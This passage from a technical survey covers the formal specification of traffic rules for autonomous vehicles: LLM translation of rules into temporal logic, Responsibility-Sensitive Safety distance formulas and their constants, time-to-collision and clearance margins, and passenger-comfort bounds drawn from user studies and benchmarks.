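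Zin and colleagues judged the translations by hand, counting one as correct only if it ran and was faithful to the rule. The four-stage prompt got 15 of the 20 rules right, while direct translation, with 19 examples in the prompt, got 12. The two methods differed on only five rules, with the four-stage prompt succeeding on four and direct translation on one. With so few rules, the difference could easily be chance.

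No method captured the rule that a driver must not begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The model also tended to produce predicates such as "safe distance" without defining them. Prolog has no built-in temporal operators, and an instruction like "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a prohibition with no reference to time, which is a serious limitation for checking traces.

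Jian and colleagues worked on a different problem, finding the provisions that apply in a given place. They sorted traffic situations into a tree of 227 tags, such as "T-intersection". For each tag, they trained a small addition to the input of a language model, Qwen3-8B, to help it identify which tags a provision mentions. A provision applies to a scene if the scene has all of the provision's tags, so a wrongly added tag can exclude the provision from scenes where it should apply, while a missing tag makes it apply too widely.

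Without this training, the model found 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it chose were correct. For example, it would attach "intersection" to a provision that only mentioned traffic lights. With the training, 76% of the tags it chose were correct, and the share of correct tags it found was almost unchanged.

The model then listed what a vehicle must and must not do in each of 896 combinations of tags, taken from a Chinese collection of 5,897 traffic scenarios. Jian and colleagues scored these lists from 0 to 1 by the words they shared with lists written by hand. Obligations scored 0.73 and prohibitions 0.77, against 0.36 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. Shared words are a weak measure of legal correctness, since "keep at least 3 m away" and "keep at most 3 m away" differ by a single word. The lists are also text, so someone still has to translate them into a form that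 a monitor can compute.

Jian and colleagues built such a monitor and ran it on 20 autonomous driving systems in a competition. According to the monitor, 85% of them made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings. Experts confirmed its findings. Their confirmation is better evidence than the word scores, but it covers only 15 scenarios.

All three papers used models that are older or much smaller than the strongest ones available in late 2026, so current accuracy may well be higher. But better models would not determine how many metres count as "safe", and their translations would still need checking.

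### Well formed and still wrong

One of the two worked examples in TR2MTL's prompt contains a mistake of the kind that a parser cannot catch. The rule is that a driver who wants to overtake should signal beforehand for *t* seconds. The formula, written here with O for "once", is

G(overtaking → O[0, t] (signal on))

This only requires the signal to have been on at some moment in the last *t* seconds. In the invented trace below, *t* is 3 seconds and the signal blinks once.

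| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal on | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Overtaking | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Signal on at some point in the last 3 s | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Signal on throughout the last 3 s | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The formula is true and the driver has broken the rule. Repairing it takes the operator H, "historically", which means "at every moment in the past interval" and which *ReasonSTL* includes in its benchmark for translating language into STL. But simply replacing O with H would go too far. If "overtaking" stays true for the whole manoeuvre, the driver would have to keep signalling until the end of it. The rule should apply only at the start:

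G( (overtaking ∧ P ¬overtaking) → H[0 s, 3 s] (signal on) )

where P again means "at the previous sample". Manas and colleagues give the faulty version as the ideal answer, so a model that reproduced it would have scored a point. Their accuracy figures measure agreement with the reference formulas, and those can be wrong too.

A wrong connective can be a more serious error. Another of their rules begins "At roundabouts and crossroads" and requires the ego vehicle to give way to pedestrians and cyclists. If a model translates this "and" literally, the rule applies only when the car is at a roundabout and a crossroads at the same time. That never happens, so every car would pass, even one that hit a pedestrian. Only the GPT models correctly translated the word as "or".

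### Ways to check a translation

One check is to compare the formula with a second one for the same rule. Two formulas are equivalent if no trace satisfies one and violates the other, so a program can search for a trace that makes

(φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ)

true. The single blink above is such a trace for the two signalling formulas. It also shows a person exactly what they disagree about. The second formula should come from an independent source, because a model that misreads a rule once may misread it five times, and then a majority vote doesn't help. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, combine this kind of comparison with model checking for rules in MTL. They describe the problem of making sure that digital rules match the original intent as unresolved. Equivalence can't resolve it alone, since two formulas can agree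 with each other and both be wrong about the law.

Model checking explores every state that a model of the traffic can reach. It can establish whether a rule's condition ever becomes true, which would expose the error in the roundabout formula, and whether a vehicle can obey all the rules at once. It can also test a vehicle's decision-making against the rules. *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach* (2021) does this for three junction rules from the UK Highway Code, tracing when and how the vehicle's control program selects each one. All these results depend on the traffic model, so checking a model without cyclists will not find a mistake in a rule about cyclists.

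Test traces with known verdicts can check formulas translated by language models just as they check hand-written ones, and they are easier to produce. Manas and colleagues simulated drives that followed or broke the rules, but they had to write the code connecting the predicates to the simulator's data themselves.

The process can also run in the other direction, from the formula to example traces. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which encodes hazardous situations from an international standard for testing automated driving, describes a tool for this called STL Debugger. The user writes a formula, looks at example traces and revises the formula if they don't match what the user meant. The tool is meant to help engineers who are new to STL, but the paper's authors, who have backgrounds in logic, found that they needed it too.

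*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) goes further by removing the writing step. A program finds the intended formula by asking a person to label traces as acceptable or not and to answer questions in ordinary language. It found every formula in its benchmark with few questions. The method has not been tested with human users, who will sometimes label a trace wrongly.

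### How well people read formulas

The remaining check is for a person to read the formula. Researchers often justify using temporal logic by saying that people can understand it. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested them on anyone other than their own authors.

They ran their own test with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw the starting position of a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with an STL specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether all plans that satisfied the specification would win the game, whether some of them could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. Each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

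On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer who did the same with the signalling formula would think of a driver who signals properly, see that the formula is true in that case, and approve it.

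Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28), but they were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Accuracy did not differ significantly between specifications shown as indented English text and those shown as decision trees, although participants tended to prefer the text.

The follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether active learning would help. In this standard teaching method, people work through the material themselves instead of only reading it. Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This was higher than in the first study, but the improvement can't be attributed to active learning, because accuracy did not differ significantly between participants who had no active learning, those who had it and those who also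 received feedback.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) argues in response to these studies that in practice experts write the specifications or engineers derive them from data. This is a fair point about untrained readers, but it is less convincing for formulas that come from data or from a language model, because experts are then reading a formula they did not write, and the 13 experienced participants did not do that reliably.

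A better objection is that the task was unusually hard, because participants had to think about all possible plans, whereas a reviewer of a traffic rule compares a formula with a sentence. Siu and colleagues cite earlier work by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers who knew LTL translated formulas into English fairly well but made more mistakes translating English into formulas. They also did better when they judged one trace at a time, though they too found it harder to recognise a mismatch than a match. This seems to favour showing reviewers example traces, or several candidate formulas to choose from. Siu and colleagues recommend trying both, but neither study tested them.

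### Structured natural language

*Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road* (Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2023) takes a middle way, writing rules in English with the fixed pattern "IF … you MUST …" and an optional "UNLESS" for exceptions. The vocabulary comes from standard lists of road features and driving behaviours. The paper's version of a Vienna Convention rule forbids overtaking a vehicle that is approaching a pedestrian crossing or has stopped just before one, unless the overtaking speed is "sufficiently slow" and an immediate stop is possible.

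Lawyers and engineers can both read this, and it clearly separates conditions from exceptions. People who know no logic can also spot some mistakes in it. For example, the Highway Code forbids using fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced. Irvine and colleagues' version forbids them only when there is fog and visibility is not seriously reduced, so it does not forbid them on a clear night. It also adds a duty to switch them on in thick fog, which is not in the quoted rule.

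The format does not guarantee that anyone can check a rule. It allows "distance to the junction is sufficient" as well as "distance to the junction is greater than 10 m". Some rules use the phrase "be aware that", which Irvine and colleagues say nobody can verify. Timing is mostly limited to what happens before, during and after a manoeuvre, and the format has no equivalent of STL's time intervals. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues were still developing the symbolic version that a computer would need.

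It is also unclear whether the format makes later steps more accurate. Manas and colleagues expect that rewriting rules in a controlled form of English would help a language model translate them. Zin and colleagues tried a similar approach, again with 19 examples in the prompt, and got 11 of 20 rules right, one fewer than with the original wording.

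## Specifying safe distances and other safety margins

The German rule on cut-ins relies on the predicate "safe distance", so a monitor can't evaluate the rule until someone decides how many metres are safe. That number depends on the speeds of both cars and on what each driver can expect of the other.

The best-known way to specify safe distances is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and based the model on the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. A car on a motorway cannot avoid a collision if the cars on all sides steer towards it, so it could never drive if it had to rule out every possible accident. RSS therefore assumes that other road users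 stay within certain limits, and requires only that the ego vehicle never cause an accident.

### Deriving the distance

In the simplest case, two cars are in one lane and the ego vehicle is behind. The gap is safe if the ego vehicle would avoid a collision even when

- the front car brakes as hard as b_f,
- the ego vehicle takes a reaction time ρ to respond, and accelerates at a until then,
- the ego vehicle then brakes only at b_r until it stands still.

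Suppose that both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), the reaction time is 1 s, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s². During the reaction time the ego vehicle travels 20 + 1 = 21 m and speeds up to 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/(2 · 4) = 60.5 m to stop, which makes 81.5 m in total. The front car stops within 20²/(2 · 8) = 25 m. The gap must therefore be at least 81.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. In general, with v_r for the speed of the rear car and v_f for that of the front car,

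d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f))

This formula compares only the points where the cars stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this is enough. If the cars ever have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

The proof assumes that b_r is smaller than b_f, which Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls crucial. This assumption fails for a car with good brakes behind a loaded truck. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, keeps that speed for one second and then brakes at 8 m/s², while the truck brakes from 25 m/s at 4 m/s². Comparing the stopping points gives a safe distance of 8.1 m. If the initial gap were below 17.1 m, however, the car would hit the truck before either had stopped. Koopman, Osyk and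 Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, extended the formula to cover collisions of this kind.

The proof also says nothing about which constants to use, and they matter a great deal. Here is the distance at 20 m/s when one constant changes and the others stay as above:

| Change | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 |
| Reaction time of 0.5 s | 40.4 |
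| No acceleration during the reaction time | 45.0 |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 61.5 |

A car following at 45 m is 11.5 m too close under the original constants, but has 8.7 m to spare if the evaluator assumes it will brake at 6 m/s².

For cars approaching each other, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. In the van episode, suppose the ego vehicle is on the wrong side of the road at 7 m/s and another car approaches at 14 m/s. Under RSS, the car on the wrong side is expected to brake harder. If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and the other car at 3 m/s², with the same reaction time and acceleration as before, they need about 76 m between them.

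RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. It assumes that two neighbouring cars accelerate towards each other during the reaction time and then brake sideways, and requires a small gap to remain. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) sets the reaction time to 0.5 s, sideways acceleration and braking to 3 m/s², and the remaining gap to 0.4 m. With these values, two cars driving exactly parallel need 1.9 m between them, but cars 1.8 m wide in the middle of adjacent 3.5 m lanes are only 1.7 m apart.

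This is less absurd than it sounds, because RSS considers a situation dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Two cars side by side in those lanes would always be in a dangerous situation, but RSS would require only that they not drift towards each other.

### The duty to respond

Like the German rule on cut-ins, RSS allows for drivers who lose the safe distance through no fault of their own. It requires a *proper response* to a short gap rather than treating the gap itself as a violation. During the reaction time, the ego vehicle may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_r or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. If the other driver fails to respond properly, the ego vehicle must also take evasive action if it can do so without causing another accident.

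A car that starts from a safe gap and always responds in this way will never hit the car in front, as long as that car neither reverses nor brakes harder than b_f. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved this by hand. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof for the lengthwise case in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. A machine-checked proof is less likely to contain an error, but it depends on the same assumptions about the other car.

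Hekmatnejad and colleagues encoded the duty in STL. In simplified notation, their lengthwise rule is

G( (safe ∧ ○ ¬safe) → ○ (P₁ ∧ P₂) )

P₁ = safe R[0, ρ) (ego acceleration ≤ a ∧ front acceleration ≥ −b_f)

P₂ = safe R[ρ, ∞) (ego acceleration ≤ −b_r ∧ front acceleration ≥ −b_f)

The predicate "safe" means that the gap is greater than d, and the operator ○ means "at the next sample". The condition "safe ∧ ○ ¬safe" is therefore true at the last sample before the gap becomes too small. R stands for "release", and φ₁ R φ₂ requires φ₂ to hold only until φ₁ becomes true. Here, the duty to brake ends once the gap is safe again.

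The formula also checks the front car, so it becomes false if that car brakes harder than b_f, even if the ego vehicle did everything right. Nine of the violations that Hekmatnejad and colleagues found with the lengthwise rule were of this kind. To evaluate only the ego vehicle, one could move the limit on the front car into the rule's condition. The formula also never applies to a recording in which the cars are too close from the start, because no safe gap is ever lost. Hekmatnejad and colleagues added a separate formula for this case.

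One of their examples comes from a recording of motorway traffic. A car changes lane about 20 m ahead of another, and the gap is at first too short. It becomes safe for an instant 5.4 s into the recording, then is too short again, but recovers by 5.7 s, before the rear driver has to brake. From 5.9 s it is too short once more. About half a second later the rear driver should have been braking at 4 m/s², but never braked that hard, which violates the rule. A human judge might sympathise more with the rear driver, since the other car created the problem by moving in so close. RSS also has a rule against reckless cut-ins, but this formula does not include it.

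### Checking RSS on recorded traffic

Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran their rules on 29 recorded motorway scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenarios for testing motion planners. The scenarios contained 48 cars on average, and the monitor compared each car with about nine neighbours. The trajectories lasted 6.8 s on average. About 5.9% of the monitored trajectories broke the rules, and including cars that were already too close at the start raised this to 12.3%. The most common violations were braking too gently and accelerating too hard sideways.

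These figures assume a reaction time of 0.5 s, which is fast for a human driver. Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by checking one busy scenario with nine sets of constants. They varied the two braking rates and the other acceleration limits together. The table below shows the number of violations.

| Assumed braking, front car and ego vehicle (m/s²) | Reaction time 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 2 s |
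|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 20 | 33 | 435 |
| 10 and 4 | 90 | 204 | 606 |
| 15 and 2 | 261 | 583 | 902 |

The same traffic thus contains between 20 and 902 violations, depending on the constants. The counts in the top row may also be too low, because the ego vehicle is assumed there to brake harder than the front car, and the distance formula can then miss collisions midway through braking. It is hard to conclude from this experiment that human drivers mostly obey RSS, because they do so only under some constants, and a violation count means little without the constants used.

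### Time to collision and clearance

RSS needs four constants for the lengthwise distance alone, while simpler margins often need only one. *Time to collision* (TTC) is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. For a car behind another in the same lane, it is

TTC = gap / (v_r − v_f)

if the rear car is faster, and infinite otherwise. If the ego vehicle is doing 20 m/s and the car 50 m ahead is doing 10 m/s, the TTC is 5 s. A rule can then require G(TTC ≥ 3 s).

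Chang and colleagues have one such rule for vehicles and another for vulnerable road users (VRUs), meaning pedestrians, cyclists and others without a vehicle body to protect them. The rule for VRUs assumes that the VRU stops suddenly while the ego vehicle keeps its speed. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 6 m/s, 10 m behind a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s, the ordinary TTC is 10 s. Under the rule for VRUs it is only 1.7 s, which makes more sense if the cyclist might fall off.

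A *fixed clearance* is simpler still. It requires the distance to another road user to stay above a threshold at all times:

G(gap > D)

Chang and colleagues set separate thresholds for vehicles in front, to the left and to the right, and for VRUs on and off the road. By default, they define "in front" by the path the ego vehicle goes on to take, and as an alternative by the direction it is pointing. The two definitions can differ on a bend, where a car parked straight ahead may be well to the side of the ego vehicle's path. The thresholds themselves can also be wrong, as human annotators found in work that a later section describes.

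Fixed clearance takes no account of speed. Passing a parked van with 0.8 m to spare is the same at walking pace as at 70 km/h, although a driver has much less time to correct a mistake at the higher speed. A clearance that grows with speed avoids this:

G(gap > D + T · speed)

For a car following another, D is often set to zero and T is the time gap, as in the two-second rule taught to many learner drivers. RSS gives the same distance for two cars at the same speed if both brake equally hard, the reaction time is T and the ego vehicle does not accelerate during that time. If the ego vehicle brakes more gently than the car in front, the RSS distance grows more than proportionally with speed. With the constants used at the start, it corresponds to a time gap of 2.3 s at 10 m/s and 3.4 s at 30 m/s.

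The margins often give different results for the same situation. The table below applies four of them to invented situations, using a fixed clearance of 2 m, a minimum TTC of 3 s, a time gap of 2 s and the same RSS constants. The RSS column gives the required distance in brackets.

| Situation | Gap (m) | Fixed clearance | TTC | Time gap | RSS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars at 20 m/s | 5 | kept | kept | broken | broken (56.5 m) |
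| Both cars at 20 m/s | 45 | kept | kept | kept | broken (56.5 m) |
| Ego vehicle at 20 m/s, stationary queue ahead | 50 | kept | broken | kept | broken (81.5 m) |
| Ego vehicle at 20 m/s, car at 35 m/s has just moved in | 10 | kept | kept | broken | kept (4.9 m) |
| Both cars stationary | 1.8 | broken | kept | kept | kept (1.5 m) |

In the first situation the ego vehicle is tailgating, but the TTC is infinite because the gap isn't closing. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle keeps its speed for one second before braking at 4 m/s², they collide 1.1 s after the front car starts to brake, with a speed difference of about 8.5 m/s. The TTC falls only once the front car is braking, which is too late to prevent the collision.

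The time gap has the opposite weakness because it doesn't depend on the speed of the car in front. It is the same for a stationary queue 50 m ahead as for a car 50 m ahead moving at the following car's speed. Requiring both a minimum time gap and a minimum TTC would catch both cases with only two constants. RSS also catches both and accounts for how hard each car can brake, but recordings usually lack that information.

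### Who sets the constants

Whoever writes the monitor usually chooses the constants, as with the thresholds in the German rules. Hekmatnejad and colleagues picked values that seemed reasonable for average passenger cars, because their data did not include vehicle types or road conditions. Developers who evaluate their own vehicles have an interest in choosing lenient values, since assuming better brakes can reclassify many violations as acceptable driving.

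Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set the constants. A following driver cannot know how well the car ahead brakes, so road users need a shared assumption about it. Assuming that the car ahead can brake very hard covers more cases but leads to very defensive driving. In the extreme case, the ego vehicle would have to treat every car ahead as stationary and keep a gap of 81.5 m at 20 m/s. They add that the constants could differ between robotic and human drivers, and between dry, wet and icy roads.

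The closest thing to a common standard is IEEE 2846-2022, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The IEEE working group describes it as a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, which developers of safety models must consider in certain scenarios. It specifies the kinds of assumption a model needs, such as how hard the car ahead might brake, but not their numerical values. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding and validating those values (IEEE, 2024). IEEE 2846-2022 excludes errors in perception and prediction, and the working group says that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. IEEE has also approved an amendment, 2846a-2025.

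Another option is to estimate the constants from data. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, infers acceleration and braking limits from recorded trajectories, separately for motorways and city streets, partly to make RSS less conservative. This makes sense for prediction but is riskier for evaluation, because the limits reflect how people happened to drive in the recordings. Few recordings contain an emergency stop, so the estimates may understate how hard the front car can brake.

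The reaction time also depends on the vehicle's design. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run outside the vehicle. The reaction time of such a system would have to include connection delays. With the constants used earlier, an extra tenth of a second of reaction time at 20 m/s adds about 3.3 m to the safe distance.

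### Is RSS too cautious?

A common objection is that RSS distances are impractical in dense traffic. If every car is 4.5 m long and keeps a gap of 56.5 m at 20 m/s, one lane carries about 1,180 cars an hour. With gaps of 36.3 m, it carries about 1,760. Other drivers also tend to move into long gaps, and the ego vehicle may have to brake each time to restore its distance.

One stated goal of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues was to avoid overly defensive driving that would confuse other drivers and block traffic, and they regard the constants as the way to control it. Mobileye's later paper *Vision Zero* (2019) aims to eliminate accidents "without compromising traffic throughput", as its full title puts it. It extends RSS to any pattern of braking and proposes one that limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, so that the car can start braking early and smoothly. The formal guarantee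 still holds, but only if all road users comply. Hasuo describes another extension that lets the ego vehicle swerve as well as brake. Since a car can often steer around an obstacle that it could not stop for, this allows shorter gaps, but only where there is free space to swerve into.

These replies show that RSS need not be as cautious as its simplest version. But Koopman and colleagues point out that brakes, tyres, slopes and road surfaces vary, and that a model that allows for the worst combination may permit very little. Sometimes it cannot guarantee safety at all, especially if conditions change during a manoeuvre, as when a car starts braking on dry road and slides onto ice. Better braking patterns do not remove these difficulties. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, each with its own constants. Where a proof of safety is possible,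 it then applies within one category and assumes that the vehicle has recognised which category it is in. A monitor would need the same information to apply the right constants, but a trace of positions and speeds does not contain it.

### Road users that nobody can see

RSS distances depend on the positions and speeds of known road users, so a child hidden behind a parked car doesn't affect them. An autonomous vehicle could drive past the parked car at full speed and still get a perfect result if no child happened to be there.

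This is a fair criticism of the distance formula, but RSS as a whole addresses the problem. One of its five basic rules is to be careful in areas with limited visibility, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject "but I couldn't see him" as an automatic excuse. They also reject the assumption that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed, since no one could then drive normally. To apply the rule, someone must therefore also choose what to assume about what might be hidden and how fast it might move.

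With such an assumption, the calculation is similar to the earlier one. Under the same constants, a car needs 29 m to stop from 10 m/s and about 12 m from 5 m/s, so if a child could step out 12 m ahead, the car should go no faster than about 5 m/s. A monitor could check that limit if the trace records which parts of the scene the vehicle could see. Hekmatnejad and colleagues encoded only the rules on following and sideways distance, so their monitor would not detect a car driving too fast past the parked car.

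## Specifying passenger comfort

A car can keep every safe distance and still be unpleasant to ride in. In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (2023), de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues distinguish three kinds of motion that bother passengers. Prolonged slow oscillation causes motion sickness, which can bring nausea, tiredness and poorer concentration. Long exposure to fast vibration is uncomfortable and may cause back pain. The third kind is a brief push, for example when the car brakes, speeds up, changes lane or takes a bend.

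Most comfort rules for driving limit *longitudinal* acceleration (speeding up and braking), *lateral* acceleration (sideways) and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Braking that builds to 2 m/s² in a tenth of a second has a jerk of 20 m/s³, compared with 2 m/s³ if it builds over a full second. Vibration plays a smaller part in these rules, partly because a trace with ten samples per second cannot represent frequencies above 5 Hz.

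### Peaks, averages, doses and sums

The simplest comfort rule in STL puts a bound on each quantity:

G( |a_long| ≤ 1.5 ∧ |a_lat| ≤ 1 ∧ |jerk| ≤ 3 )

The bounds, in m/s² and m/s³, are round numbers close to some of the research findings below. As with any "always" formula, the result depends only on the worst moment.

ISO 2631, the international standard on human exposure to vibration, uses an average instead. A filter first gives more weight to the frequencies that people are most sensitive to. With w for the filtered acceleration and T for the length of the drive, the measure is

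average = √( (1/T) ∫ w(t)² dt )

For motion sickness, the standard has a different filter that favours slow oscillation, at around one swing every five or six seconds, and it does not divide by the duration:

dose = √( ∫ w(t)² dt )

This *motion sickness dose* therefore keeps growing as long as the motion lasts. For vertical motion, the standard estimates the percentage of people who will vomit as roughly a third of the dose. STL can handle the dose too, because a monitor can compute the accumulated dose as an extra signal and check G(dose ≤ D).

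Chang and colleagues set no bounds. Their three comfort rules ask the ego vehicle to minimise sums over all the samples of a drive:

Σ ‖a(t) − a(t − 1)‖,  Σ |a_long(t)|,  Σ |a_lat(t)|

The first of these represents jerk. For clearance, by contrast, their default is to score only the worst moment.

The choice of comfort measure can reverse the ranking of two drives. Suppose a car travels along a straight road at 12 m/s for about ten minutes and then brakes to a standstill at 4 m/s², with the brakes taking half a second to build up and half a second to release. A second car drives the same road at the same speed without braking, but sways from side to side for ten minutes. Each full cycle takes 5 s, moves the car 0.38 m to either side of its course and produces at most 0.6 m/s² of lateral acceleration. The sums of acceleration in the table are multiplied by the time between samples so that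 they don't depend on the sampling rate.

| Measure | One hard brake | Long gentle sway | Worse drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak acceleration (m/s²) | 4.0 | 0.6 | brake |
| Peak jerk (m/s³) | 8.0 | 0.75 | brake |
| Longitudinal plus lateral sum (m/s) | 12 | 229 | sway |
| Sum of changes in acceleration (m/s²) | 8 | 288 | sway |
| Dose, before filtering (m/s^1.5) | 6.7 | 10.4 | sway |

The first drive violates the STL formula and the second satisfies it, but the first scores better on the sums and the dose. Filtering would widen the difference in dose, since the sway is close to the frequency that the filter weights most heavily. Both rankings are reasonable, since a passenger holding a cup of coffee would probably complain about the first drive and one trying to read about the second.

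With plain sums, a car that brakes to a standstill from 12 m/s has a longitudinal sum of 12 m/s, the speed it has lost, however hard it brakes. A gentle stop at 1 m/s² and an emergency stop at 8 m/s² therefore get the same score. The jerk sum differs between the two stops, at 2 and 16 m/s², but it doesn't depend on how suddenly the brakes come on. Squaring each term before adding, as in ISO 2631, would fix both problems. A car that never sets off also gets a perfect score, and a longer journey usually gets a worse one. Sums are therefore most useful for comparing drives over the same route, alongside a separate rule that rewards progress.

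### What people tolerate

De Winkel and colleagues tested 23 university staff and students, with an average age of 29, in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform. The participants sat in the driver's seat with their eyes closed and rated the discomfort of 136 short movements. They then matched their own numbers to seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible", which let the researchers compare people who had used different scales.

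The table gives the highest peak acceleration (in m/s²) that received each label, for smooth pulses with a jerk of 8 m/s³. Any acceleration higher than the value in the last row was labelled "terrible".

| Label | Forwards | Backwards | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
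| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

de Winkel and colleagues suggest "so-so" as the limit of acceptable acceleration. That limit agrees fairly well with earlier work on public transport. A 1976 survey by Hoberock, which they cite, put acceptable longitudinal acceleration at up to about 1.1 to 1.5 m/s².

These thresholds are less certain for real braking. The strongest pulse in the experiment peaked at 2 m/s², so the highest forward and backward thresholds are extrapolations. Each pulse lasted at most 2.5 s and consisted of a push in one direction followed immediately by an equal push in the other. The platform could move only about half a metre from its centre, so it could not produce long, strong pushes like the hard brake in the example.

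Unexpectedly, higher jerk went with slightly less discomfort on average, probably because the pulses were also shorter. A smooth pulse peaking at 1.1 m/s² lasts 0.86 s with a jerk of 8 m/s³ and 0.46 s with a jerk of 15 m/s³. Some participants said that the shortest pulses were over too quickly to matter, while others said that a stronger kick felt worse. The experiment could not separate the effects of jerk and pulse duration, so it does not show that jerk is harmless, but it also gives little support to any particular bound on jerk.

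Responses also differed between participants. Stronger acceleration increased discomfort for 22 of the 23 participants, but higher jerk reduced it for 12, increased it for 6 and had no clear effect on the rest. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain the difference. Backward pulses were less comfortable than forward ones for 12 participants and more comfortable for 6.

The ISO 2631 vibration measure accounted for only 24% of the variation in a typical participant's discomfort ratings, compared with 75% for a statistical model that used peak acceleration, jerk, direction and pulse shape. Discomfort fell as frequency rose, whereas the ISO measure predicted the opposite. These results are a good reason not to use the measure for single pulses, but the experiment did not test sustained vibration, which the measure is meant for.

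Bounds on jerk are also hard to transfer between studies, because measured jerk depends on how the researchers smoothed the signal. If acceleration changes by 1 m/s² between two samples a tenth of a second apart, the jerk is 10 m/s³. Averaged over a second, the same change gives 1 m/s³. In Förstberg's study of Swedish trains, cited by de Winkel and colleagues, changing the filters moved the comfort threshold for lateral jerk from 0.42 to 1.18 m/s³. A comfort specification should therefore state the filter as well as the bound, because otherwise two monitors can produce different results for the same drive.

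Bounds can also be learned from human driving. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) uses recordings from nuPlan (2023), a motion-planning benchmark with over 1,300 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore. Its comfort predicate is positive only if the strongest acceleration in each of four directions stays below that direction's threshold. Training adjusts the thresholds so that human drives score well, while a correction keeps tightening them because they could otherwise grow until every drive passed.

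The learned thresholds were 1.10 m/s² forwards, 1.05 backwards, 0.90 to the left and 0.95 to the right. They are close to the user-study values that Xiong and colleagues compare them with, which match the "so-so" row above. This is some evidence that the simulator thresholds are realistic, though the learned values presumably depend in part on the strength of the correction. The threshold for the right also had a standard deviation of 0.51 m/s² across five training runs. Xiong and colleagues attribute such variation to differences between places, such as Boston's narrow streets and the wide boulevards of Las Vegas.

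*User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and Solernou, 2025) examines how a vehicle's motion and its closeness to its surroundings affect comfort, and whether people prefer automated driving that resembles their own. *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle* (Guo, Kedia and colleagues) describes a repeatable braking test for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The test varies the initial speed and the distance available for stopping, which together determine how hard the car has to brake.

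### The bounds in nuPlan and NAVSIM

Driving benchmarks use much looser limits. NAVSIM, which scores short planned trajectories on scenes derived from nuPlan's recordings, uses the same comfort bounds as nuPlan. They appear in Autoware's *EPDMS Metrics*, an adaptation of NAVSIM's score for the open-source driving software Autoware:

| Quantity | Bound | "So-so" limit in the simulator study |
|---|---|---|
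| Forward acceleration | 2.40 m/s² | 1.23 m/s² |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² | 1.13 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Longitudinal jerk | 4.13 m/s³ | none |
| Jerk in all directions combined | 8.37 m/s³ | none |
| Yaw rate (how fast the car turns) | 0.95 rad/s | none |
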